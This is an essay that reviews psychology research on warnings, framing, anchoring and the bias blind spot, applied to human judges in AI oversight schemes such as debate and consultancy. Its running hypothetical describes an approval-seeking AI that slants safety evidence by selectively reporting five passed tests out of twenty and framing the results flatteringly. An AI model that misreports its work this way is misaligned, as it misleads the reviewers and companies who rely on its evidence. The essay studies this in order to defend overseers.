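# Does forewarning protect human overseers from framing in AI-presented evidence?

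## Human judges, presentation effects and warnings

Forewarning means telling people, before they see a message, that it may mislead them or that its author wants to persuade them. Psychologists have run experiments on it since at least 1961. It matters to AI safety because some schemes for supervising AI systems depend on a person, called the judge or overseer, who judges evidence that the AI itself has chosen, worded and laid out. If training has pushed the AI towards winning approval, it may slant that evidence, and the easiest protection to add is a sentence of warning.

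Suppose a safety reviewer has to approve AI-written control software before a company can use it. The AI that wrote the software also ran twenty tests on it. It gives the reviewer the results of five, all of which the software passed, and does not mention the other fifteen. It describes the results as a 96% success rate, meaning that the software behaved correctly in 96% of the trial runs within those five tests. It puts a tidy one-page summary with a chart first. The company warned the reviewer in advance that the AI might be slanting the evidence.

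A presentation effect is a change in judgment that comes from how evidence is worded, selected or laid out rather than from what is true. It may mislead a reviewer even when nothing in the evidence is false.

A 96% success rate and a 4% failure rate describe the same runs, yet a reader may feel easier about the first. Psychologists call it a framing effect when logically equivalent descriptions lead to different judgments. A reviewer who suspects one here can undo it by subtracting the success rate from 100%, which requires no further information.

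Selection, the presenter's choice of which true items to show and which to leave out, is different. If an AI has the results of twenty tests and shows a reviewer five passes, rereading those five won't reveal the other fifteen. How strongly the five passes count as evidence depends on how many results the AI had to choose from and how it chose. A reviewer who doesn't know there were twenty can suspect that some are missing but can't tell how many.

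The summary and the chart are part of format, which includes layout, length, order, style and graphics. A format effect is harder to identify than a slanted phrase because a clean layout makes the file look like careful work without making any claim that the reviewer could restate in neutral words.

True statements can mislead on a large scale. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death and the official investigation were real. No evidence at the time connected the death with the vaccine, but the headline made it easy to infer a link. Facebook users shared the story more than any other between January and March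 2021.

### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of a framing effect is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. Under program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

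Another 155 students read the same story with different wording. Under program C, "400 people will die". Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, and 78% chose D. C is the same program as A, and D is the same as B, so the wording alone reduced the share choosing the certain outcome by 50 percentage points.

The result holds up well. *Framing Effect*, by Brohmer and von Götz, describes a replication in 36 laboratories with more than 6,000 participants. Choices reversed in 31 of the laboratories, and none of the other five found the opposite pattern. Carelessness and ignorance do not seem to explain the result. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and found that framing effects persisted with real money in their other problems.

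They also observed that people are normally unaware of the alternative frame and of its influence on them. A warning would have to make them aware of both. Awareness may not be enough, though, because people who notice that their two answers conflict are often unsure which one to give up. The disease problem has no correct answer to guide them. The safety reviewer is better placed, because the software either is or isn't safe enough and someone may later find out which.

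### Where the human judgment enters

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people correctly evaluate AI systems that know or can do more than they do. The simplest existing method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. The alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects random rating errors to average out during training and worries more about systematic ones, which judges make repeatedly in the same direction. For example, if judges consistently give tidy summaries higher ratings, training will reward tidy summaries, and hiring more judges with the same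 weakness will not help. People also judge outputs after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and does not have to survey everything relevant to holidays. The proposal rests on the claim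 that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but the judge still decides from a transcript in which each side has worded every line to win. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran with human debaters, the judge could not read the story under discussion and saw only verified quotations that the debaters picked, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The protection against selective quotation was an opponent with access to the same story.

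In consultancy, a single expert, human or AI, argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, and judges have mostly done worse with it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of training from human feedback, in which a person has a single unreliable expert and cannot check the source. A judge who knows these rules is already rather strongly forewarned, because half of the consultants are arguing for something false. Always trusting the consultant would give 50% accuracy, so the judge has nothing to lose by being suspicious.

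In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which developers would also train the model on how strongly evaluators believed it, so that it learned to be convincing. Later experiments have mostly left that step out. The safety reviewer's situation is an open consultancy in which the reviewer decides whether to accept or reject the AI's answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Gemini model allowed to choose its side chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges were weaker language models standing in for people. A judge who rejected all of such a consultant's answers out of suspicion would mostly be rejecting correct ones.

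### Forewarning, inoculation and debiasing

A forewarning comes before the message. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a review of the experiments, distinguishes warnings of persuasive intent from warnings that give the topic and position of the coming appeal. "The AI may be slanting the evidence" is close to the first kind, and "The AI will argue that the software is ready for use" is an example of the second. Someone who knows the position can start thinking of counterarguments at once, while someone who knows only the intent can resent the attempt but has nothing yet to argue against. Neither warning identifies which tests are missing.

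Inoculation adds practice to the warning. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened example of the misleading argument or technique, together with its refutation. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish issue-based inoculation, which targets a particular false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which targets a trick used across many claims. They also distinguish passive forms, which supply the counterargument, from active forms, in which people produce their own, often in a game. The company could inoculate its reviewer by showing a made-up file with two passed tests out of ten and explaining that even bad software passes some tests. Wood and Quinn left inoculation studies out of their review because these studies give people information about the issue itself. If an inoculated judge does better, the warning may have contributed little to the improvement.

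Debiasing is the broadest of the terms. It covers any procedure, training or change of task meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment, with or without a warning. In one of their experiments, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before talking to the AI. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, by making people consider the opposite answer. A rule that the AI must hand over all twenty test results would also be debiasing, and it would not require the reviewer to be vigilant.

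Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a technique that the psychologist Anderson called inoculation, in which people write plausible explanations for every competing hypothesis before they read anything. The technique includes no warning, so it counts as debiasing under the definitions above.

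### Two yardsticks for a warning

To see how much of a presentation effect survives a warning, an experiment needs three groups. Imagine many reviewers estimating the probability that the control software is safe. The control group sees all twenty results in a plain table and says 40% on average. A group that sees the slanted file without a warning says 80%. A third group sees the same file after a warning and says 60%. The residual effect is the share of the original effect that remains:

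residual effect = (warned − control) / (unwarned − control)

With these invented figures, the residual effect is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5, so the warning removed half of the effect. A value of 1 means that the warning did nothing, and 0 means that it removed the effect completely. Negative values mean that people overcorrected. For example, a warned group that said 30% would be underrating the software, with a residual effect of −0.25. Values above 1 mean that the warning increased the effect. Where no neutral version exists, as in the disease problem, one can divide the gap between responses to the two wordings among warned people by the same gap among unwarned people.

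The ratio is unstable when the original effect of the slanted presentation is small, so it is hard to interpret without the size of that effect. It is also an average, so it hides differences between reviewers. A residual effect of 0.5 could mean that every reviewer corrected halfway, or that half corrected fully and the rest not at all. This difference matters when an AI system needs only one reviewer's approval, because that approval could come from someone who did not correct at all.

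The other yardstick is discrimination: how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, as distinct from how readily the judge accepts claims in general. A warning can make people harder to convince without making them any better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a method for separating these things, treats every claim as leaving the judge with some impression of credibility. True claims leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the judge accepts whatever lies above a threshold. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). To calculate it, one converts the acceptance rates into z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve, and subtracts:

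d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Consider a judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and after a warning accepts 75% and 40%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90% | 75% |
| False claims accepted | 60% | 40% |
| Correct decisions if half of the claims are true | 65% | 67.5% |
| Correct decisions if 84% of the claims are true | 82% | 73% |
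| d′ | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The warning has made this judge stricter and, if anything, a little less able to tell true claims from false ones. The judge accepts a third fewer false claims, but d′ has fallen from about 1.03 to 0.93. If the judge had only raised the threshold until 40% of false claims got through, about 78% of true claims would still have passed. The actual figure is 75%.

The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure here because it depends on the mix of claims. With the warning, it rises if half of the claims are true but falls steeply if 84% are, the rate at which the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' study chose correctly on text questions without a source article. The warning no longer improves this judge's accuracy once more than about 57% of claims are true. The gap between the two acceptance rates is also misleading. It grows from 30 to 35 points in the example,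 which many researchers would report as better discernment. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, shows that shifts in people's thresholds distort such difference scores, and recommends measures from signal detection theory. One of these, d′, assumes that impressions of true and false claims are equally spread out, so a change as small as the one above deserves little weight.

In research on warnings, van der Linden and colleagues report that some inoculation treatments slightly lower people's trust in ambiguous but real news, although discernment improves overall. They add that experiments can appear to show a rise in general scepticism because they include more false items than true ones.

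For the reviewer with the five passed tests, we need to know whether the warning reduces the effect of the slanted file, whether it removes that effect, and whether it makes the reviewer more accurate about which software is safe. An experiment that contains only misleading files can answer the first two questions but not the third, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

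## How people correct for a known bias, and why the correction falls short

A warned reviewer still has to work out how the slanted file has changed their opinion, and then undo the change. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) called an unwanted influence on a judgment "mental contamination" and argued that people can remove it only if several conditions hold at once. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions: people must be aware that a bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to make the correction.

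### What a warning supplies

The safety reviewer has read that the AI may be slanting the evidence. But they can't tell by introspection whether this particular file has shifted their opinion, because a slanted opinion feels much like a well-founded one.

Motivation is the easiest condition to meet, because a safety reviewer already wants to get the answer right and the warning adds a reason to take care. The direction of the bias is usually easy to guess as well. An AI trained to win approval will tend to make the software look safer than it is, so the reviewer should correct by becoming less confident that it is safe.

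The size of the bias is much harder to judge. Suppose the reviewer feels 80% sure that the software is safe. To correct properly, they would need to know how sure they would have been after reading all twenty results in a plain table. They can't tell from the warning whether that figure is 75% or 40%.

Reviewers can write down any number they like, but they still need a way to correct their judgment. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) describes two ways to do this. People can redo the judgment without the suspect material if enough sound material remains. Otherwise, they can only shift their answer in the opposite direction, which requires a belief about how strong the influence was. The safety reviewer can use the first method to correct for the 96% success rate. But the reviewer has no sound set of results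 to go back to when correcting for the choice of five passed tests, and so has to pick a discount.

The discount determines how much of the effect survives. If the presentation raised a judgment by an amount b, and the person guesses that it raised it by g and subtracts that, then

residual effect = (b − g) / b = 1 − g/b

If the slanted file added 40 points to the reviewer's confidence and the reviewer takes off 10, three quarters of the effect remains. If the reviewer takes off 60, they overcorrect by 20 points, half the original effect, and now underrate the software. The size of the correction depends on the reviewer's guess about how much the file influenced them.

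Warnings about a bias can fail in more than one way. In a passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke surveyed earlier attempts to make people aware of a biasing influence. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. Undercorrection and overcorrection would cancel out if people's answers scattered around the right one within a single task, which is presumably the reasoning behind Econlib's remark that an economist might count the mixture in favour of human rationality. In the experiments below, however, people mostly undercorrect for one kind of influence and overcorrect for another, so a systematic error remains in each.

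### An arbitrary number

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number that people have just considered, is a convenient test. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, participants spun a wheel of fortune, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had started from a low number gave much lower estimates than those who had started from a high one. The wheel's number carries no information about the true percentage, so any movement towards it is an error, and the right correction removes all of it. The right correction is rarely so clear for evidence from an AI, because five passed tests do carry some information.

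Wilson and colleagues used an even less relevant number. They gave students a sticky note with an "identification number" that was supposedly random but always close to 1930. The students copied the number, judged whether it was greater or less than the number of physicians in the local Yellow Pages, and then estimated how many physicians there were. Students who never saw such a number guessed about 220 on average. In one variant, people skipped the comparison with physicians and only checked whether their number was greater than 1920 or 1940. This still raised their estimates, but counting the number's digits did not. The more attention a task required people to pay to the number, the more it raised their estimates.

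Knowledge of the subject offered some protection. When students guessed how many countries belong to the United Nations (159 at the time), the number 1930 raised the guesses of those who said they knew little about it, but not those of the others. This is only slightly reassuring for scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the AI.

The researchers then tested whether motivation would reduce the effect by offering 58 students a prize, dinner for two, for the most accurate answer. For some the prize question was the one about physicians, and for the rest it was a later one about varieties of rice. The sticky note had a strong effect overall, and the prize did not detectably reduce it, although the groups were so small that a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed. The prize did change how students judged their own susceptibility. Those competing on the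 physicians question thought the number had influenced them less than it influenced others, while those competing on the rice question thought it had influenced them more.

The fifth study tested warnings on 408 students in nine groups of about 45. One group saw no identification number, and another saw it without a warning. The other seven read that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, with an example and the request "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you". Five of these groups also read, correctly, that large numbers raise estimates, one read, wrongly, that they lower estimates, and one read nothing about the direction of the effect. Depending on the group, students read the warning before seeing the identification number, after copying it, after comparing it with the number of physicians, or after giving their estimate, which they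 could then revise.

Every group that had seen the number, warned or not, gave significantly higher estimates than the group that had not. The students warned last gave their first estimate before reading any warning, so their average of 745 shows how much the number influenced people who had no particular reason to resist it. The residual effects below use 745 as the unwarned level and 219 as the control level.

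| Warning | When students read it | Average estimate | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number, no warning | – | 219 | 0 |
| Number, no warning yet | – | 745 | 1 |
| Large numbers raise estimates | Before the number | 487 | 0.51 |
| The same, and mentions the identification number | Before the number | 539 | 0.61 |
| The same, and mentions the identification number | After copying it, before the comparison | 501 | 0.54 |
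| Large numbers lower estimates (false) | Before the number | 641 | 0.80 |

The identification number raised the average estimate by about 526 physicians, but correctly warned students answered as if it had added only 206 to 258. Warnings that explicitly mentioned the number worked no visibly better than the general warning.

Students used what they read about the direction of the bias, even when it was false. The misinformed group gave higher estimates than the three correctly informed groups, a statistically significant difference. A company that misjudged which way its AI was slanting evidence could therefore make its reviewers' judgments less accurate by warning them.

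The figure of roughly one half is less reliable than its decimals suggest, because the answers varied so much that the standard pairwise test found no reliable difference between any two of the groups that had seen the number, including the warned and unwarned students. The students warned last provide better evidence that people correct at all, because each can be compared with their own earlier answer. They lowered their estimates significantly, but their revised average was still significantly above 219, which puts their residual effect somewhere between 0 and 1. Some may have lowered their answers only because the warning implied that they should. Wilson and colleagues doubt this, since the answers were anonymous, but if it happened, the real correction was even smaller.

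The researchers think the correction fell short because students knew from the warnings that the number could affect them and in which direction, but not by how much. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't quite test it. A direct test would need one more group, who read that a number near 1930 adds about 500 to the average guess.

### Suspecting other people

A simpler explanation for why students took off too little may be that most of them did not think the number had affected them. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant "no effect", students in the fifth study rated the influence on their own answer at 5.23 and the influence on other people's at 5.53. The warnings persuaded students that people in general are susceptible, but did not change how they rated the influence on their own answers. Ratings of the influence on other people's answers ranged from 4.92 in the misinformed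 group to 6.06 among those warned last. Students who reported no influence at all still averaged 365, well above the 219 of students who never saw a number.

People tend to see themselves as less susceptible to bias than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it fully in *The Bias Blind Spot* in 2002. They described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students in neutral language, as "effects" or "tendencies". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75.

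A follow-up study came closer to a forewarning experiment, although participants learned about the bias only after making their judgments. Another 91 students compared themselves with their fellow students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and the researchers asked how an accurate and objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said it would be less flattering than their own ratings. Most stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were surely right, since some students really are more dependable than average. The sticky-note experiment doesn't have this problem, because nobody had a good reason to move their answer towards an identification number, and the people who denied doing so had, as a group, done it.

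The blind spot replicates well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated others as more biased than themselves by a full standard deviation, compared with 0.86 in the original. After reading about the better-than-average effect, only 21% of the Hong Kong students and 18% of the Americans admitted that their self-ratings might be inflated. These percentages include everyone, whereas Pronin and colleagues counted only people who had rated themselves above average. The Hong Kong students were taking a course in social psychology and already knew about heuristics and biases.

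Pronin and colleagues had also found no such gap for procrastination and fear of public speaking, which people easily notice in themselves. With larger samples, Chandrashekar and colleagues found one about a third as large as the gap for biases. So people admit more readily to faults they can observe, but not as readily as the original result suggested.

This difference fits the usual explanation. Pronin (2007) argues in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people check themselves for bias by introspection, but biases tend to work without leaving anything for introspection to find. People judge others by their behaviour, where the bias shows. A conscientious reviewer who asks "Has this file swayed me?" would therefore find no sign of bias and feel reassured.

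Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias blind spot. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, doctors consider themselves immune to the influence of gifts from drug companies but think their peers' judgments are strongly affected. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites similar findings about forensic experts, who see bias as a problem in other experts' work but much less so in their own. Like people who oversee AI, both groups evaluate evidence for a living, sometimes from people with a stake in the result.

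*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* quotes the decision analysts Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, who consider awareness the best protection against all psychological traps. It contrasts this with the view that decision makers may not recognise their own fallibility until they experience it, and so need training as well as information. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa expect aware people to build tests and routines into their decisions that catch errors, rather than expecting awareness to remove the distortions. Such routines could work even for people who are sure they don't need them.

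### Anchors that people supply themselves

*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) reported the most encouraging result on anchoring and warnings, though later work called it into question. Epley and Gilovich thought that earlier researchers had tested warnings on the wrong kind of anchor. In the studies above, the experimenter provides the number, but people often come up with a starting point themselves. When asked at what temperature vodka freezes, many will think of the freezing point of water, know that vodka's must be lower, and work downwards until they reach a plausible value. They tend to stop at the near edge of the plausible range, so their answers end up too close to the starting point.

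In this account, people can correct for such "self-generated" anchors by adjusting further, and a warning can prompt them to do that. A provided anchor instead affects which facts people recall. Someone asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 starts recalling facts that fit a date around 1920, and these facts then bias the estimate. More effort at the end doesn't help much, because the recalled facts are already skewed. As this account predicts, Epley and Gilovich reported that warnings and financial incentives affected answers to questions with self-generated anchors but had no effect on answers to questions with provided anchors. The study of warnings had 48 participants, recruited in a Boston train station.

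Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the original experiment three times with a total of about 600 people. They used the original questions and a warning about an estate agent who thinks of the last house she valued and lets its price influence her estimate of the next. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. Across all three samples, it had no reliable effect on adjustment from either kind of anchor.

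FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two other attempts to repeat related work by Epley and Gilovich. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) reported evidence against the claim that forewarning changes how far people adjust from anchors they generate themselves. The atlas classes the result of Röseler and colleagues (2024) as mixed. Anchoring itself was robust, but the factors that supposedly strengthen or weaken it, including forewarning, were not.

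Simmons et al. (2010) question whether the distinction is fundamental. They found that people do try to adjust away from provided anchors, but that their uncertainty about which direction to move hides the adjustment. If one person moves up by 30 from an anchor and another moves down by 30, the average doesn't change, and the experimenter sees no adjustment. Direction might also help explain why Wilson and colleagues saw signs of correction where Smith and Norris saw none. Wilson's students in Virginia read that large numbers would raise their estimates, whereas Smith and Norris used the estate agent's story, in which an anchor can cause either underestimation or overestimation. This is a conjecture, since the experiments also differ in other ways. If it is right, "the AI may be making the software look safer than it is" should work better as a warning than "the AI's presentation may bias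 you".

### Information that someone has withdrawn

People often keep relying on a retracted claim even when they clearly remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. For example, people might read in an incident report that a faulty sensor caused a crash, then learn from a later note that the sensor was fine. It seems obvious that they should now give the sensor explanation no weight, but they often still reason as if the sensor had failed.

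People's corrections often fall short. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 participants shifted their opinion by at least half a point towards a piece of misinformation. After the researchers retracted it, 364 of them (72%) were still at least half a point away from their original opinion in the same direction.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tried to prevent the continued influence effect by warning people at the outset that they might be misled. A specific warning, which explained the effect in detail, reduced people's reliance on the outdated information but did not eliminate it. A general warning, which reminded people that the media do not always check facts before publishing them, was less effective.

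A further experiment combined the specific warning with a plausible alternative explanation for the event. This reduced the effect more than the warning alone but did not eliminate it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* explains why an alternative might help. People build a mental model of what caused an event, and a bare retraction leaves a gap in it. They often prefer a complete model that is wrong to an incomplete one. For example, readers who are told that a faulty sensor didn't cause a crash are left without a cause, and adding that a loose cable did gives them one.

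These results suggest that not knowing the size of the bias is only part of why warned people fall short. A reader who knows that the sensor story deserves no weight still may not know how many of their other conclusions rest on it. For example, they may have decided that the manufacturer is careless, and then read the maintenance records in that light. To correct fully, they would have to trace and redo each of those steps. Unlike a warning alone, an alternative explanation helps them redo those steps.

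The evidence slightly favours warning people before they see misleading material rather than after. Fitzsimons et al. (2002), in *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice*, describe work by Menon and Raghubir on how easily things come to mind, which people often use as a clue when making judgments. People rely on this ease less once they learn that it is a poor clue, but it still affects their judgments if they learn this only after experiencing the ease or difficulty of recall. Wilson and colleagues found no reliable difference between early and late warnings about an anchor, though with groups of 45 they could have missed a moderate one. An early warning can change how people read the material, whereas a late one leaves them to correct an opinion they have already formed.

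### Correcting too far

Strack and colleagues produced the opposite error without giving any warning. Their 83 participants, students at a German university, first took what they thought was a hearing test, in which they listened to tones and wrote down the word that came before each one. Some students wrote down several words meaning "friendly" or "helpful", while the others wrote down several meaning "dishonourable". Everyone then searched a list for numbers divisible by 7. Finally, they heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend at risk of failing, which could be seen as either helpful or dishonest, and rated how likeable Thomas was.

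Half of the students answered four questions about the hearing test shortly before the story, such as how well they could remember which adjectives had gone with a high tone. Nobody suggested to them that the words might affect their opinion of Thomas. On a scale where 9 is the most likeable, the average ratings were:

| | After friendly words | After dishonourable words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
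| Not reminded of the words | 6.10 | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| Reminded of the words | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |

Students liked Thomas better after friendly words if they got no reminder, but better after dishonourable ones if they did. Dividing the second difference by the first gives a residual effect of about −1.2, so the reminded students ended up slightly further off, in the opposite direction, than if they had not corrected at all.

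The result depended on how the students answered. They also described Thomas in a sentence, and two judges who did not know which words each student had heard scored how positive the sentences were. In these scores, the reminder almost exactly cancelled the influence of the words but did not reverse it. The overcorrection may therefore have come partly from students adjusting a number on a scale, as one would expect when people compensate without rethinking. These differences are imprecise, though, because each group had only about 20 students.

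Wilson and colleagues suggest that people overcorrect for a few adjectives and undercorrect for a number on a sticky note because they have different everyday theories about the two. They readily believe that unpleasant words could worsen their view of someone, so they compensate heavily. They can't believe that an identification number could affect their estimate of how many physicians there are, so they hardly compensate. In the formula above, g is large for adjectives and small for anchors, whatever the true b is. Wilson and colleagues admit that this is speculative, but it explains both results with one mechanism. It also fits a case in which people corrected by about the right amount. Most people know that they compare themselves with others when they shouldn't, and in an experiment by Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995), people who realised that another person's performance was irrelevant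 to their own adequately discounted the comparison if they had the motivation and mental capacity.

People also correct more for unfavourable information than for favourable information. In the table, the reminder raised ratings by 2 points after dishonourable words and lowered them by only half a point after friendly ones. Strack and colleagues cite a simulated trial in which mock jurors likewise adjusted their verdicts more for discredited evidence of guilt than for discredited evidence of innocence. One proposed explanation is that people assume others are decent, so they don't suspect that favourable information has changed their minds. If reviewers treat software the same way, they will correct least for a slant in its favour, which is the slant to expect from an AI seeking approval.

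A warning that produced the right correction on average could still leave a reviewer wrong about most files. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 points off their confidence whenever an AI wrote the file. If a file had inflated their confidence by 40 points, they are still 20 points too confident, and if it had not inflated it at all, they are 20 points too doubtful. The files stay in the same order from most to least convincing, so the discount has the same effect as a stricter threshold and does not improve discrimination. To improve it, the reviewer would have to know which files deserve a larger discount.

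## Warnings against framed wording and misleading charts

Students in the sticky-note experiment who were correctly warned still showed about half of the anchor's effect. Warnings about framed wording have worked better. In two experiments that drew people's attention to a frame, less than a fifth of its effect remained. But both samples were small, and the warned people agreed with each other without clearly becoming more accurate.

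### A tool that is right 80% of the time

In 2010 Cheng and Wu tested weak and strong warnings on online shoppers who had read positively or negatively framed information. A weak warning is a general reminder that wording can bias people, while a strong one identifies the frame used in what they are reading. According to *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids* (Septiari and Goedono, 2020), the strong warning worked better, but the framing still had some effect on the shoppers' attitudes.

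Septiari and Goedono then tried both kinds of warning in auditing, mostly with undergraduates at an Indonesian university. Participants played auditors estimating how much of the money customers owed a company would never be paid. The company's managers put it at 600,000 rupiah. After making their own estimate, participants saw that their firm's forecasting tool recommended 750,000. Some read that the tool was correct in 8 cases out of 10 (80% accurate), and others that it was incorrect in 2 cases out of 10 (20% inaccurate). Participants could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the tool's figure, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it.

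The weak warning reminded people that information "described in different ways can affect your judgment and lead to biased decisions". The strong one stated that the information about the tool's reliability was "presented in a way that is positive (or negative)" and might affect their choice. Participants read the warning before making their final estimate but apparently after seeing the tool's track record, whereas a strict forewarning would come before the track record.

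| Warning | Reliance after "80% accurate" | Reliance after "20% inaccurate" | Difference (from unrounded averages) | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Weak | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The warnings reduced the framing effect (the difference between the unwarned and warned groups is statistically significant, p = 0.03), but it is less clear that they eliminated it. Septiari and Goedono predicted that warned people would rely on the tool to a similar degree under both frames, and they took the lack of a significant difference as confirmation. But each of the six groups had only 12 to 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the two warnings are pooled, the remaining difference between the frames is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.06, which is compatible with anything from a modest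 reversal to about half of the original effect.

The table also covers only the 78 of 104 participants who passed a set of checks, one of which asked how strong the warning had felt. Septiari and Goedono found no difference between those who passed and those who failed, but the results still come only from people who noticed the warning and understood it as intended, while a company also has to rely on reviewers who skim past its warnings.

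The weak warning worked at least as well as the strong one, unlike in Cheng and Wu's study. The result also differs from 2002 work on auditors by Clarkson, Emby and Watt, who warned people against judging a decision by its outcome and found that strong instructions worked better than weak ones. Septiari and Goedono suggest that auditors work under so much pressure that even a mild reminder makes them careful. Their scenario added pressure by putting the chance of a lawsuit at 95% if the accounts turned out to be materially wrong. However, they got consistent results from another 30 students who read nothing about a lawsuit. This counts slightly against their explanation, although 30 people spread over six groups are too few to show much.

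### Highlighting the words

Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2015), in *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects*, used a gentler intervention than a warning. Schuldt and colleagues had found in 2011 that Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change". Baumer and colleagues repeated the question with 303 people recruited online. In half of the surveys, the question was whether the world's temperature had been "going up", a phenomenon sometimes called global warming. In the other half, it was whether the temperature had been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called climate change.

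Some participants first read a short explanation of frames as ways of thinking that organise facts, define problems and suggest remedies. It ended with the statement that "words or phrases that might indicate different framings have been highlighted", and the survey then highlighted the phrases above. Nobody told these participants that the wording might mislead them, and they never saw the alternative wording.

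The researchers excluded self-described centrists, leaving 179 liberals and 69 conservatives. Among conservatives, belief without the highlighting averaged 3.82 out of 7 for global warming and 4.59 for climate change. With it, the averages were 5.31 and 5.36. The gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.05, with a residual effect of about 0.06.

The reduction was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only about 17 conservatives took each version of the survey, so the second gap could be much larger than 0.05. The researchers also asked how much responsibility the US government should have for dealing with the problem. They report that highlighting nearly eliminated the framing effect there too, but the evidence is weaker because the change in the framing effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

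The highlighting also raised conservatives' belief under both wordings, by about 1.5 points for "global warming" and 0.8 for "climate change". This is strange, because a highlighted phrase contains no evidence about the climate. Baumer and colleagues welcome the increase as a sign that people had questioned their prior beliefs and become less polarised, but it is rather worrying for someone who wants to protect a judge from slanted evidence. The two highlighted groups agreed with each other but not with either of the groups that saw no highlighting, so the highlighting did more than remove the influence of the wording.

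Researchers call wordings like "global warming" and "climate change" emphasis frames, because they make some considerations seem more important than others. Unlike the wordings in the disease problem, these two aren't logically equivalent. "Global warming" refers to a rise in average temperatures, while "climate change" also covers other changes, including unseasonable cold, so someone could sensibly be more confident of one than of the other. Druckman argued in 2004 that careful thought need not remove the effect of an emphasis frame, since a careful person may still decide that the emphasised consideration matters most. The highlighting result goes against his argument, but it also shows why a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

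### Why frames may be easier to correct for than anchors

The simplest explanation is that readers can see a frame and restate it, whereas the students with the sticky notes had to guess the size of the bias. Once a warning prompts an auditor to look at the wording, an auditor who reads that a tool is 80% accurate can work out that it is 20% inaccurate and notice whether this sounds worse.

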